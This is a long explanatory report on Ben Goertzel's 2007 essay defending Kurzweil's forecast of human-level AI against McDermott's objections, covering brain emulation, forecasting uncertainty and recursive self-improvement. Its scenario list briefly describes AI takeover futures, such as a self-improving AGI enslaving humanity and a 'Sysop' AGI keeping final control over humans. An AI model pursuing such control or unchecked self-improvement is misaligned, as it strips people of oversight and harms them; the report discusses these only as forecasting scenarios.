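# Ben Goertzel's 2007 essay on Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI and the Singularity

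## The essay, the dispute it joined, and the futures it compares

In December 2007, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, in which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2007) responded to Ray Kurzweil and Drew McDermott. Kurzweil, an inventor, had forecast in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that human-level AI, meaning AI whose abilities roughly match a person's, would arrive by 2029. He put the Singularity, a period in which AI-driven progress becomes too fast for humans to follow or predict, at 2045. McDermott, a Yale computer scientist, had reviewed the book unfavorably in the same journal in 2006. Goertzel sided mostly with Kurzweil and rejected most of McDermott's objections. He found Kurzweil's route to human-level AI plausible but too confidently stated, and guessed that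 a different route would get there sooner.

### The three authors

Kurzweil came to forecasting from engineering. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* credits him with the first optical scanner that could read any typeface, a reading machine for the blind, and several best-selling books about the future. In his 2005 book, he arrived at the date of 2029 for human-level AI by extending past growth in computing power and brain scanning. He expected it to come from human-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in detail and running a working copy on a computer.

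McDermott (2006) replied in the seven-page *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI*, objecting among other things that Kurzweil had not proved that any Singularity was on its way. McDermott had taught at Yale since 1976, according to his obituary (Beecher & Bennett, *Drew V. McDermott*, 2022), and had seen AI researchers promise too much before. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 panel that he opened by describing a worst case in which, within five years, the big American and Japanese government programmes fail, the startups fold, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. Some people were already calling this an "AI Winter". McDermott thought it unlikely, but funding did fall sharply in the late 1980s. On the same panel, his Yale colleague Roger Schank recalled that the AI researcher Eugene Charniak had told him a decade earlier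 that he was promising too much. Schank had answered that he could do it all in ten years, and he told the audience that the ten years had passed and he had not done it.

Goertzel began his essay with this history. He also had a stake in the answer. He ran Novamente, a small company trying to build a general thinking machine, and was director of research at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with making such machines safe. Two months before the essay appeared, he told Norm Nason, in the interview *Ben Goertzel* (2007), that "we got the AGI design right" and that he knew of nobody else who had. He called a Singularity by 2020 "patently achievable" given a concerted effort, which was 25 years before Kurzweil's date. Novamente had supported itself for six years through software consulting. Early in 2007 it turned to a single business, software characters for online virtual worlds,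 and the essay's faster route to human-level AI also relies on virtual worlds. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but when he ranks his own route above Kurzweil's, he is also judging his own company's product.

The essay fills pages 1161–1173 of volume 171, issue 18, where it appears among sceptical papers. In the contents list on dblp, a computer science bibliography (*Artificial Intelligence, Volume 171*), it follows a paper by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus on why one school of AI had failed and comes before McCarthy (2007), *From here to human-level AI*. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, was sure that human-level AI would come and inclined to bet on this century. But he thought it almost certainly needed new ideas, and nobody can predict when those will arrive: "maybe five years, maybe five hundred years". The issue ends with a short paper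 by McDermott.

### Narrow AI, AGI and the trouble with "human-level"

Most AI programs in 2007 did one thing, and Goertzel calls such software narrow AI. In his examples, a chess program, however strong, cannot apply its knowledge of strategy to another game, and a program that diagnoses one kind of cancer from patient data cannot diagnose another until people rework it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can solve complex problems in many domains and transfer knowledge between them. A program that cannot transfer knowledge this way is not AGI, even if it is superhuman in its own domain.

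Much depends on whether researchers can build general intelligence by solving enough small problems and piecing the solutions together. Goertzel told Nason that many researchers expected this to work, among them Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field. If so, the field was already on its way to AGI and needed no special programme. Goertzel thought narrow and general problems were different in quality, so no collection of narrow programs would become an AGI, which would mean that most AI researchers were not working towards one. Today's large language models fit neither view well, because their developers trained them first on what looks like a narrow task, predicting the next piece of a text, and got abilities that carry across many domains.

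Kurzweil used "strong AI" to mean AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence. Goertzel avoids the term because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, rather than just behaving as if it had one. A machine could meet Kurzweil's definition even if philosophers still disagreed about whether it had a mind. Goertzel had been promoting "artificial general intelligence" instead, a phrase that IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* traces to a suggestion by Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind.

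Goertzel also dislikes the term "human-level", for two reasons. People may not be the most intelligent minds possible, so their level is an odd endpoint to choose. The term is also hard to apply to a machine whose strengths and weaknesses differ from ours, such as a program that proves theorems better than a professor but understands jokes worse than a child.

*Level-headed* (Charniak and McDermott, 2007; dblp lists only McDermott), the last paper in the issue, supports Goertzel on the second point. Its abstract begins, "I don't believe that human-level intelligence is a well defined goal," and predicts that the mileposts will keep changing as researchers learn more about thinking, as will people's regard for past achievements. Goertzel draws a milder conclusion from the vagueness, which he treats as a reason to pick a better word and get on with the work. But it also counts against any forecast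 with a year attached, including his own, since two people can agree on every fact about what a machine does and still disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived.

### The case for working on AGI

AI research originally aimed at general intelligence, but by 2007 this was a fringe interest. In Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang describes the topic in those years as "less taboo (though still far from popular)", with a few bold books and a few meetings devoted to it. Google was rumoured to be building an AGI in secret. Goertzel visited the company, talked with its research director, Peter Norvig, and others, and explained in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (2007) why he doubted the rumour. He was also helping to establish AGI as an academic subject. UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel* lists him as programme chair of the first conference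 on AGI, in 2008.

Goertzel argues in the essay that AGI belongs at the centre of AI research and deserves a large share of the effort. He points out that researchers in other sciences do not restrict themselves to work that will produce results soon. Physicists look for a unified theory of the forces of nature, medical researchers work on gene therapy, and a research community works on quantum computers, though by 2007 none of these efforts had achieved what its supporters hoped for.

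The three comparisons are not equally useful. Gene therapists had a clear approach, because many inherited diseases come from a fault in one identified gene, and a working copy of that gene ought to help. US regulators did approve the first gene therapy for an inherited disease, though not until 2017. In quantum computing, the mathematician Peter Shor had proved in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor big numbers quickly, so researchers knew what the machine would do before anyone could build it. AGI in 2007 had no such theorem and no agreed mechanism. It looked more like unified physics, where able people have worked for decades without an experimentally confirmed theory. That comparison still supports a modest version of the plea for funding, since the search for a unified theory does get funded, but it doesn't support giving AGI a large share. None of the three comparisons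 is evidence that the money would have produced AGI.

Goertzel later collected some evidence on this himself in *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), a survey of experts at the 2009 AGI conference. Most expected human-level AI within decades, but they doubted that massive research funding would do much to bring it about, especially if it went to only a few approaches. Their doubt carried some weight at the time, because people who attend an AGI conference have every motive to say that AGI needs more money. It now looks mistaken, since the language models of the 2020s improved in large part because companies put huge amounts of money and computing power into essentially one approach. Goertzel's broader plea has fared much better, as several of the largest AI developers now declare AGI to be their goal.

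### Where the Singularity came from

Goertzel takes his idea of the Singularity more from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, than from Kurzweil. Vinge notes in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* that he first wrote about it in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave a fuller statement of the idea and made superhuman intelligence its essence. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of a coming "singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant only faster technical progress of the ordinary kind.

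Vinge quotes the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good, who described it in the 1960s. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This is recursive self-improvement, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge adds that each round would take less time than the last because the designers would be cleverer, and that to humans the change might look like a runaway process. He writes that "our models must be discarded" at that point.

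Goertzel's conclusion, as summarized by Proulx (2007), contrasts Kurzweil's overconfidence with Vinge's emphasis on how little anyone can know about the future. The contrast is fair for what follows the Singularity, which Kurzweil describes at length and Vinge says nobody can foresee. It is less fair for the date, because Vinge also made a confident forecast. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, though Kurzweil gives a single year. Good had earlier thought it more likely than not that people would build a machine with superhuman intelligence in the twentieth century, but they did not.

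Vinge also took seriously the possibility that no Singularity would come. He thought single neurons might be far more powerful than most people assumed, which would leave computers of the early 1990s up to ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress would then stall before any machine "woke up". In 2007 he gave a talk on futures without a Singularity. His practice of considering several possible futures is similar to Goertzel's method.

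### Several futures instead of one forecast

Scenario analysis means describing several possible futures in detail and judging each, instead of forecasting one. Goertzel recommends it for questions too uncertain for ordinary prediction, and he cites its successful use at the oil company Shell and in South Africa. Shell's planners used it in the early 1970s to get managers thinking about a sudden jump in the oil price, and the company was better prepared than its rivals when the jump came in 1973. In South Africa, as apartheid was ending, a group of politicians, activists, business people and academics developed four scenarios for the country's next decade. In one, the white government refused a real settlement, and in another, a new government overspent and caused an economic crash. The scenarios helped people agree on which futures to avoid even when they could not agree on a plan.

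For AGI, Goertzel suggests that AI researchers, technology forecasters and leaders from business and society should do the same together. His own list is a first sketch:

- Steady incremental progress: narrow AI keeps improving with no great breakthrough, until after decades or centuries the patchwork amounts to human-level AI.
- Dead end: narrow AI goes on succeeding in its separate domains but never adds up, and AGI proves too hard, either because people are not clever enough to build it or because digital computers lack something that minds need.
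- AGI-based Singularity: AGI arrives and radical change follows, in one of six variants.
  - Skynet, after the *Terminator* films: a superhuman AGI improves itself, then enslaves or destroys humanity.
  - Kurzweil: AGI comes from human-brain emulation and blends into human society until the line between person and machine blurs.
  - Sysop: a superhuman AGI runs our part of the universe much as a system operator runs a network, ending scarcity but keeping final control.
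  - AI Big Brother: frightened leaders use AI to watch everybody, and stop anyone else from building an AGI.
  - Singularity Steward: people build an AGI whose job is to study the Singularity and work out how to start one safely.
  - Coherent Extrapolated Volition: an AI works out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, then puts that into practice.

The Sysop and Coherent Extrapolated Volition scenarios come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute.

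Of the six variants, only the Kurzweil variant specifies how AGI comes about. The others mostly concern who ends up in control, and a brain emulation could serve as the Steward or the Big Brother as well as any other machine. The list therefore cannot settle whether brain copying or direct engineering will produce AGI first, the point on which Goertzel and Kurzweil differ most. If, as Vinge argues, nobody can see past the Singularity, a description of life under a Sysop is also closer to fiction than to planning. The variants are most useful for the years just before the Singularity, when people still choose what to build and who runs it.

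The list lets Goertzel praise Kurzweil without accepting his forecast. He credits the book with "an excellent job of fleshing out one particular plausible scenario", which is high praise in scenario analysis, where a good scenario has to be detailed and coherent but not necessarily likely. He complains that people are habitually overconfident about the odds, and that Kurzweil should have given his estimates confidence intervals, ranges wide enough to show how unsure he was.

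Adding detail to a forecast lowers its probability. Suppose a future depends on three developments, each with a 70 percent chance given the ones before it. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, even though each step is likely. Yet readers tend to find a vivid, specific story easier to believe than a vague one, and Kurzweil's book is very specific. Goertzel counters this by listing other futures alongside Kurzweil's, but he gives no probabilities for any of them.

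## Kurzweil's 2029 date: how it is derived, what Goertzel accepts, and how it stands

To reach 2029, Kurzweil first estimated how much computation a human brain performs and calculated that a computer that fast would cost $1,000 by about 2020. He then added roughly a decade for the software, because fast hardware alone doesn't make a computer intelligent.

### Measuring the brain in calculations per second

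To estimate the brain's speed, Kurzweil started from small parts of it whose work engineers had already reproduced on a computer, and scaled up. The roboticist Hans Moravec had studied the retina, which detects edges and movement about ten million times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 computer instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retinal tissue that does this work, which puts the whole brain at about 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) calculations per second. Kurzweil's book sets this beside other estimates:

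| Starting point | Reasoning | Whole brain, calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | 10⁹ for tissue 75,000 times lighter than the brain | 10¹⁴ |
| Locating sounds | 10¹¹ for about 0.1% of the brain's neurons | 10¹⁴ |
| Cerebellum, a region that helps control movement | 10⁸ for 10,000 neurons, out of 10¹¹ in the brain | 10¹⁵ |
| Every connection between neurons | 10¹⁴ connections, up to 200 signals a second each, 1,000 calculations per signal | 10¹⁹ |

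Kurzweil settled on 10¹⁶ calculations per second to be safe, and thought 10¹⁹ might be necessary only for copying a particular person, including their memories. The lower figure assumes that engineers understand what each brain region does and have written a more efficient program to do it. Human-brain emulation, as Goertzel discusses it, would need closer to 10¹⁹.

Errors of this size didn't worry Kurzweil, because on an exponential curve they cause only short delays. He calculated that the Singularity would come only about eight years later if his estimate was a thousand times too low, and about 21 years later if it was a billion times too low.

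### Adding hardware, scanning and software

In 2005 a personal computer managed a little over 10⁹ calculations a second. Kurzweil projected from past growth that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2025, and he moved the date up to about 2020 by counting on specialised chips and on idle computers borrowed over the internet. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. Computers costing $1,000 are behind his forecast. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale for $999 in January 2025, does about 5.6 × 10¹³ ordinary arithmetic operations a second, or at most 1.8 × 10¹⁵ at the very low precision that some AI programs tolerate. That is between 6 and 180 times slower than he forecast, though by Kurzweil's own reasoning the shortfall would delay his timeline by only a few years.

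Kurzweil's software argument rests on brain scanning. He claimed that the resolution of noninvasive brain scanners and the amount of brain data were both doubling about every year. He expected that by the 2020s, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its neurons from close up. Researchers would then turn the data into working models of each brain region. He made much the same case to AI researchers in a July 2006 talk, according to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*. In the talk, he named both AI research and the study of the brain as sources of machine intelligence, so he was less committed to pure brain copying than Goertzel's essay suggests.

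The decade Kurzweil allows for software is the weakest step in his derivation. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument with page numbers and points out that he never measures software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress. He shows that brain data is growing fast, but not how much of it is needed. His graphs support a date for cheap computing, but the nine or ten years he adds for software are a judgement.

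The argument for the later date of 2045 has a similar gap. Kurzweil expected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for all living human brains combined. At a trillion dollars a year in computer spending, each year's new machines would have a billion times that capacity, and he called this point the Singularity. AI Impacts sees no reason why the threshold should be a billion, when by Kurzweil's figures each year's new machines would already match the combined capacity of all human brains in the early 2030s.

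*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* accuses Kurzweil of cherry-picking by leaving out the many technologies that have not improved exponentially. This objection weakens his claim of a general law more than his 2029 date, which requires only that computing and brain science keep improving.

### Why Goertzel calls it an existence proof

Goertzel treats Kurzweil's argument as similar to an existence proof, which in mathematics shows that at least one thing of a certain kind exists, but not that it is the best or only one. Kurzweil describes one route to human-level AI, brain emulation, whose main requirements can be extrapolated from past measurements. Other routes, such as direct engineering, may be quicker. Human-level AI would arrive by the fastest route, so a sound date for brain emulation would also be the latest date for human-level AI.

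Goertzel thinks hardware and scanning are easier to predict than AI software. Computers and scanners improve through steady engineering advances, and their speed and resolution are easy to plot. Progress in AI software depends on somebody having the right idea, and there is no unit for measuring how close a design is to general intelligence.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, offer a test that supports Kurzweil. They ask whether a trend would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, passes easily, as long as technological civilisation and perhaps free markets survive. The arrival of AI does much worse, because accidents of modern society could have made it far easier or far harder to reach. Kurzweil's route still has some of this problem,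 because turning brain scans into working models takes ideas as well as equipment.

As a sign of progress, Goertzel cites a 2007 IBM simulation of "half a mouse brain", which was a generous description. *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations* (Modha, 2007) reports 8 million simulated neurons, about as many as in one hemisphere of a mouse's cortex (the brain's outer layer). A whole mouse brain has about 70 million. Each simulated neuron had 6,300 connections, and the model filled the memory of a supercomputer with 4,096 processors. The computer took ten seconds to simulate one second of activity, and the run was brief. The wiring was synthetic and largely random because nobody had a map of the real connections, so the simulation showed that a computer could keep track of that many neurons but did not copy any part of a mouse's brain.

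Still, the result understandably appealed to someone who wanted to extrapolate. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 10,750 times as many as the model, and running the simulation at full speed would take another factor of ten, so computing power would have to double about 17 times. If supercomputer power doubles every year, a simulation this crude reaches human size in 2024, and if it doubles every two years, around 2040. No similar calculation gives a date for the wiring diagram.

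### The missing confidence interval

Goertzel wanted Kurzweil to give a range of dates, and his own range was very wide. He considered human-level AI plausible by 2015 or 2020, gave even 2010 a non-negligible chance, and allowed that it might not come until after 2100. His manuscript mistakenly attaches Kurzweil's 2045 date to human-level AI, which Kurzweil predicted for 2029, but his criticism applies to either year.

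A probability curve shows what Kurzweil left out, though the numbers here are illustrative and come from neither Kurzweil nor Goertzel. Suppose the wait for human-level AI, counted from 2007, follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve that starts at zero and has a long tail of late dates. A median of 22 years gives an even chance of arrival by 2029. The curve's width depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait. The chance of arrival within *t* years is Φ((ln *t* − ln 22)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 2015, *t* is 8. If σ is 0.8, the expression in the outer brackets is −1.26, and the chance is about 10 percent.

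| Human-level AI arrives | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2010 | under 1% | 5% |
| By 2015 | 10% | 20% |
| By 2020 | 26% | 33% |
| By 2029 | 50% | 50% |
| After 2100 | 4% | 11% |

A forecaster who says only "2029" could have either curve in mind. Even the narrower curve, with σ at 0.8, spreads its middle 90 percent from about 2013 to 2089. Goertzel's words fit the wider curve better, since the narrower one gives a chance below one percent by 2010, which is hard to call more than negligible. A planner would want to know which curve Kurzweil meant, because the wider one leaves a one-in-nine chance that human-level AI does not come this century.

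McCarthy went further in the same issue with his "maybe five years, maybe five hundred". He probably didn't mean it as a statistic, but if we treat it as a 90 percent range on the same kind of curve, the median is 50 years, or 2057, and the chance by 2100 is about two in three. This fits well with his inclination to bet on this century.

McCarthy and Goertzel disagree about what anyone can extrapolate. McCarthy thought AI lacked a way to handle common-sense situations, where nobody can list in advance which facts will matter, and he looked for one mainly in formal logic. Nobody can predict from hardware trends when such an idea will come. An important one came ten years later, in 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. These models handle many common-sense situations by learning from huge amounts of text, with little of the formal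 logic McCarthy emphasised. He was right that the field needed new ideas, and his range was wide enough to allow for one this soon.

### Brain emulation in late 2026

Researchers are nowhere near a working copy of a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found complete wiring diagrams only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece was about the same size, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

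A wiring diagram also leaves out how strongly each neuron responds and when it fires, so modellers need recordings from living brains. Nobody has recorded every signal from at least 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the rate at which researchers can record neural data grew about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025, doubling roughly every two and a half years. Doubling every year, the pace Kurzweil claimed for scanning resolution and brain data, would have multiplied it by about 130,000. The measures are not identical, but differences in definition alone cannot explain such a large gap.

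The blood-cell robots have not appeared either. Researchers instead make connectomes from dead tissue, which they cut into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph under an electron microscope. The economist John Quiggin was right to doubt this part of the forecast. In his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, which he republished in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), he found "a lot of hype but little real progress" in nanotechnology.

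The cost of mapping neurons does show the exponential progress Kurzweil describes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm connectome, finished in 1986, and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would put a human connectome at around $100 billion. That is a huge sum for neuroscience, but AI companies now spend more than that on data centres in a year.

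Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a 2025 simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. GeekWire reports that it ran up to 32 times slower than a living brain. The Fugaku team modelled each neuron as a tree of hundreds of interacting parts, whereas IBM's run 18 years earlier used a simple formula, so the new simulation is far more detailed even though its neuron count and speed look no better. Other groups have run much cruder simulations at close to human scale. Modellers lack enough data to make any of these simulations behave like a particular brain.

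In March 2026 the company Eon Systems took a model of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons, based on a complete wiring diagram, and connected it to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the simulated fly cannot form memories, because the model has no rules for changing its connections. A simulated human brain with the same defect could not learn anything new, so it would not be human-level AI.

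The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) puts full emulation of a fly or larval zebrafish three to eight years away and that of a human "likely a few decades away". The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will spend five years collecting. Even on schedule, the data collection alone will run past 2029.

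### Whether human-level AI has arrived

If the 2029 forecast depended on brain emulation, it would already be almost certain to fail. But other kinds of AI have advanced so quickly that some people think human-level AI has arrived ahead of that date. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

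AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. The society, which runs the conference series Goertzel helped to start, compared Astra's results with the many tests researchers have proposed. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests programs on unfamiliar games without instructions, it scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in one that preserved its reasoning between moves. On practical computer tasks, it scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Nobody had tried it on several of the other proposed tests. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, warns against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI.

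The answer therefore depends on the definition. Today's best models meet Goertzel's definition of AGI, but "human-level" describes them poorly when scores are as uneven as Astra's, much as he warned. Kurzweil tied 2029 to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The AGI Society cites evidence from earlier GPT models on that test, so by that measure his date may have been later than necessary.

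### Kurzweil's record, and the route he expected

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil again gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes him saying that people have "already" put language and purpose inside a machine, but he gives no new dates there.

Kurzweil's record on other predictions is mixed, so it gives only limited guidance on how far to trust these forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check predictions from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and found them surprisingly good. They also found his own scoring of those predictions very inaccurate, which made the researchers more doubtful of his later ones. He has done worse on medicine. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter critical of him, cites his 2009 claim that technology would be able to return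 him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which did not come true.

Many recent AI forecasters did worse than Kurzweil because they expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including some from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of one, the Navier–Stokes problem. According to the AGI Society, an internal OpenAI model produced the proof, and the company then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it. The wide confidence intervals that Goertzel wanted would have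 helped these forecasters too.

None of the leading AI systems is a copy of a brain. Max Schons, who led the work on the 2025 brain emulation report, told the Allen Institute that language models replicate some human behaviour without using the brain's architecture. Kurzweil's hardware curve still mattered, because cheaper computing made it possible to train these models, but his scanning curve contributed little. Cheaper computing would also have helped almost any other approach that could use more of it. He deserves credit for seeing in 2005 that growth in computing could bring human-level AI within about 25 years, but on current estimates the route he described in most detail would have missed his date by decades.

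## McDermott's objections and Goertzel's replies

Goertzel answers five objections from McDermott's 2006 review. This report takes the objections, including the phrase "without limit", from Goertzel's essay, so they are an opponent's summary of what McDermott argued.

### The demand for proof

McDermott complained that Kurzweil never proves that a Singularity is coming. Goertzel doesn't claim that Kurzweil proves it. Nobody can prove a forecast about a whole civilisation, and Goertzel asks only whether Kurzweil's scenario is plausible.

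That answers the objection to the word "proof", but a better objection remains. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that an initially improbable claim needs strong evidence before anyone should believe it. If a reader gives the Singularity a 1 percent chance and then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the Singularity is coming as if it isn't, the chance rises only to about 9 percent. Kurzweil's graphs are good evidence that computers would get faster, but much weaker evidence about how faster computers would change history.

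### Whether a copied brain would explain intelligence

McDermott's second objection was that scanning a brain into a computer would not teach people how intelligence works. Engineers could reproduce 86 billion neurons knowing only that each copy matches the original.

Goertzel replies that Kurzweil never meant to stop at the copy. He reads a path of four steps into the book:

1. Scan human brains in detail.
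2. Run working emulations of them.
3. Study the emulations to learn how they produce intelligence.
4. Use that knowledge to build new AGI systems that can improve themselves.

Understanding comes at step three, and Goertzel expects it to be much easier to gain from a digital brain than from a living one. An experimenter could record every neuron at once, save the brain's state, change a single connection and run the same second again. The philosopher David Chalmers later made the same point in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), writing that brute-force emulation could come first and theory could follow once people can experiment on the result.

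The last two steps are also necessary. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) distinguishes between ways of making intelligence based on whether people can easily improve the method. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to produce geniuses by doing it better. Emulation has the same problem, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain isn't any smarter. To get past human level, somebody has to modify the copy, run it faster, or learn enough from it to build something else.

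Kurzweil's dates leave 16 years for this work, from human-level AI in 2029 to the Singularity in 2045. If, on Goertzel's reading, understanding comes only after emulation, the first copies would need computing power closer to Kurzweil's higher figure of 10¹⁹ calculations per second than to the 10¹⁶ he used for his dates. By Kurzweil's estimate, this would delay them by about eight years, leaving about eight years for the work unless the Singularity is also delayed.

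Research on the roundworm *C. elegans* gives another reason for caution. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since 1986 and still can't fully explain its behaviour. The comparison is unfair to Goertzel in one respect, because a running emulation would teach them far more than a diagram. But a human brain has about 280 million times as many neurons, and Kurzweil's graphs don't show that 16 years would be enough.

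Goertzel's best argument for a short gap is that the researchers need not be human. As computing gets cheaper, the same budget pays for more artificial scientists. If the cost halves every two years, a budget that pays for one in 2029 would pay for 256 in 2045. If the cost halves every year, it would pay for more than 65,000.

People still disagree about whether 256 copies would do 256 times the work. The question came up in the online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and a co-author reply to critics such as Thorstad. The co-author imagines duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a top laboratory. Her copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring people has to accept ever weaker candidates. A commenter answered that a company staffed entirely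 by Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement between different people. Both points seem right. Copies help most with work that divides into many separate tasks, and least when everyone is stuck for lack of one idea. Goertzel could also scan different people, which would help with the blind spots.

Goertzel's reply to this objection succeeds overall. McDermott is right that a copy of a brain explains nothing by itself, but it would be very useful to study.

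### Whether it would confirm computationalism

McDermott went further and said that even a working copy would not confirm computationalism, which he defined as the view that a system's computational state determines its state of mind, regardless of the physical material that carries the computation. He had defended a computational account of consciousness in his 2001 book *Mind and Mechanism*, and his objection here was to the idea that the experiment could confirm such a view.

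If the copy talked, joked and remembered just as the original person did, that would refute people such as the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that no ordinary computer can reproduce what a brain does, but not John Searle, who accepts that a computer might reproduce all of it and still have no mind. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) describes Searle's distinction between simulating a thing and instantiating it, or actually producing it. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, and on his view a simulated brain need not understand anything. The copy's claim to be conscious would not settle the matter, since an accurate simulation would make that claim whether or not it was conscious.

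McDermott is right on this point, but it does little to weaken Kurzweil's argument. Chalmers sets the problem aside and measures intelligence purely by behaviour, because machines that behave superintelligently will transform the world whether or not they have minds. According to Chalmers, Kurzweil himself accepts that it takes a "leap of faith" to believe anybody else is conscious.

The question does matter for step three. If computationalism is true, a scanned brain would have the mind of the person it came from, and stopping it, altering it and running it again would be experiments on a person. Researchers would lose much of the freedom that made a digital brain attractive.

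### Whether the step past human level is circular

McDermott's third objection concerns how machines would get from human-level intelligence to something higher. Kurzweil says they will redesign themselves, but if only a superhuman designer could produce a superhuman machine, he has assumed what he set out to explain.

Goertzel replies that minds could improve through a series of small steps. If people build M1, a mind slightly better than they are at building minds, then M1 can build M2, which is slightly better again, and M2 can build M3. The argument requires only that people can build M1 and that there is some reason to think the later steps resemble the first.

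This means Kurzweil's argument is not circular. It also shows that the first machine must be good at designing minds. A machine could outperform everyone at chess, law and medicine and still not be M1. Thorstad remarks that many of Alan Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but were much less capable of designing a computer.

Goertzel also borrows an analogy from J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI and nanotechnology, who compares a self-improving AI with the scientific community. Scientists keep improving the means of doing science, and nobody thinks this is circular. They build better instruments, which help them make discoveries that lead to even better instruments. Individual scientists today have much the same brains as those of 1700, but together they can do vastly more.

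But science is also a well-documented case of self-improvement getting harder. Thorstad cites research on drug development, where a billion dollars (adjusted for inflation) paid for more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 by spending far more on research, as each unit of research effort became 18 times less productive. The easy discoveries came first, and an artificial scientist would face the same remaining problems as a human one. Hall's analogy therefore supports Goertzel's view that a system can improve itself more than it supports his view of how fast that would happen.

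### Improvement "without limit"

Kurzweil also expects machines to go on improving "without limit". McDermott objected that this assumes there are general principles of intelligence, which a machine could apply repeatedly to become more intelligent. If intelligence is instead a large collection of separate skills, each with its own tricks, a machine might perfect them all and then be unable to improve further.

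General principles do exist on paper. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites any part of itself once it can prove that the change is an improvement. Chalmers notes the large practical obstacles to using such machines to reach AI. Goertzel relies on the chain of minds here too, but it can't do this job. Everything depends on the size of the later steps, as a simple calculation shows. Give human designers a score of 100 and let the first machine score 110:

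| Gain at each step | After 3 steps | After 10 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points, then 5, 2.5 and so on, halving | 117.5 | 119.98 | Never passes 120 |
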